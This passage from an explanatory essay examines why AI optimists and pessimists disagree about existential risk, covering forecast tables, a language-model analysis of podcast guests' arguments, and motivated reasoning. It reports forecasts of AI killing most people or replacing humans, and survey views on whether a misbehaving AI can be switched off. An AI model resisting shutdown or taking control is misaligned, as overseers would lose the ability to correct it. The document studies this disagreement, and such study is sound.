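| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
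| Any of the wider range of bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 |
| Any of them within a thousand years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

Most of the narrowing comes from considering a wider range of outcomes rather than a longer period. The optimists thought AI could do great harm this century but found it very hard to believe that it would kill everyone or nearly everyone. For one outcome, a large fall in well-being by 2100 caused by human misuse of AI, they gave a higher probability (4%) than the pessimists did (2%).

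Timing explains much of the remaining disagreement. The median optimist gave a 12% chance of one of the bad outcomes happening between 2100 and 2200, and a 20% chance of one happening in the following eight centuries. The pessimists gave 3% and 1%, because they expected the danger to come sooner. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the median optimist and 88% for the median pessimist). But the median pessimist expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median optimist not until 2450. Optimists argued that AI would still lack physical abilities, that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that societies might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

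Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, and many participants stressed how little confidence they had in such numbers. The answers still help diagnose the disagreement. An optimist who disliked believing that AI could end badly would have had little reason to say 30%, so her answer makes a general reluctance to think badly of AI a less likely explanation. Wishful thinking is still possible, because she might find a distant disaster easier to accept than one in her grandchildren's lifetime.

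### Disagreement among podcast guests

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, compared people's reasoning without bringing them together to debate. They analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026.

The study used language models to summarise each guest's views and break them down into conclusions and premises. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations. The study then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, producing 9,182 pairs. If one person could not consistently hold both conclusions, the models looked for the premises that conflicted. A conflict counted as a *root* if it would remain after any other conflict was settled. At each step, two models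 worked independently and a third made the final decision.

The two sides contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The roots of their disagreements were mostly causal claims and forecasts:

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

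Definitions make up the small remainder. The last column gives the shares expected if every kind of premise were equally likely to cause a conflict. Speakers clashed over forecasts more than twice as often as expected, and over current facts and evaluations less often.

Koçak and colleagues compare the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. According to Field, Yampolskiy has put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 99% and LeCun has put it below 1%, so their odds differ by a factor of more than 9,800. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. The models used in the study traced their disagreement to three roots. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, thinks good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep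 modifying themselves, and argues that countermeasures cannot help against a disaster that allows no second chance.

Evaluations mattered more in the debate over AI companions, where they accounted for 33.4% of all disagreements, including those that were not roots. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who develops companion chatbots, says that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he considers contact with real people better. Speakers in this debate also used more evaluative premises (25.6%), and with only 65 opposing conclusions to compare, the difference between the two percentages could be chance. The result does show that the method can detect conflicts over values when speakers express them.

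Speakers often leave their values unstated, so a study of transcripts might miss them. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in premises that an argument needed but the speaker had not stated, and 42.5% of the evaluative premises recorded were filled in this way. Two doctoral students checked whether the models had faithfully represented the arguments they extracted from 30 of the summaries, and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. Faithfulness is easier to judge than whether a conflict between two arguments is a root or what type it is.

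The evaluative category also covers more than values. It includes the investor Marc Andreessen's premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, which is a standard for judging evidence. Two people who want the same future could disagree about that standard, so the 11.1% may overstate how often the speakers disagreed about what is desirable.

The guests on one technology podcast are not a representative sample of people who argue about AI. Koçak and colleagues also analyse only the reasons speakers give for their views, and make no claim about why speakers hold them. If someone expects AI to improve gradually because he hopes it will, his expectation will appear in the models as a forecast, just as it would if he had reached it by studying past technologies.

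### Wishes and temperament

Koçak and colleagues cite the 2023 project as independent support for their view that differences in causal models and forecasts, rather than moral conflict, drive these disagreements. Rosenberg and colleagues are more cautious, saying that so little convergence after so much discussion raises the question of how much people's beliefs come from explicit arguments. They mention as alternatives worldviews that are hard to put into words and "potentially non-epistemic factors", meaning influences unrelated to the truth, and cite research on motivated reasoning.

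Some of the optimists' comments suggest that they cared about catastrophe as much as the pessimists did. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," Gus wrote. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. People who would act on a risk that low could often agree with the pessimists about policy, despite giving very different probabilities.

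People who share a horror of extinction can still hope to be right. One reader of the Institute's summary argued that pessimists have more at stake, because if they are correct, they are among the most important people in history, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. The reader accepted that superforecasters might also be biased. They may, for example, want to keep a reputation for resisting alarm.

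In Field's survey, respondents who wanted AI to surpass the best human scientists soon gave an average rating of 3.4 out of 5 to the claim that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Those who never wanted anyone to build such a system gave it an average of 1.8. This difference might also suggest wishful thinking, since people who are eager for the technology may persuade themselves that it is safe. But someone who has concluded that AI is easy to switch off has less reason to want a delay, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations.

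Personality may also explain some of the disagreement. The Institute's researchers noticed that the optimists spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, and wondered whether they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the pessimists were more open to new experience. If traits like these affect how readily people imagine a world very different from the present one, they could give people different priors even if they want the same things. We can't tell from the forecasts alone whether this happened, because a wish can multiply a person's odds by the same factor as a difference in priors.
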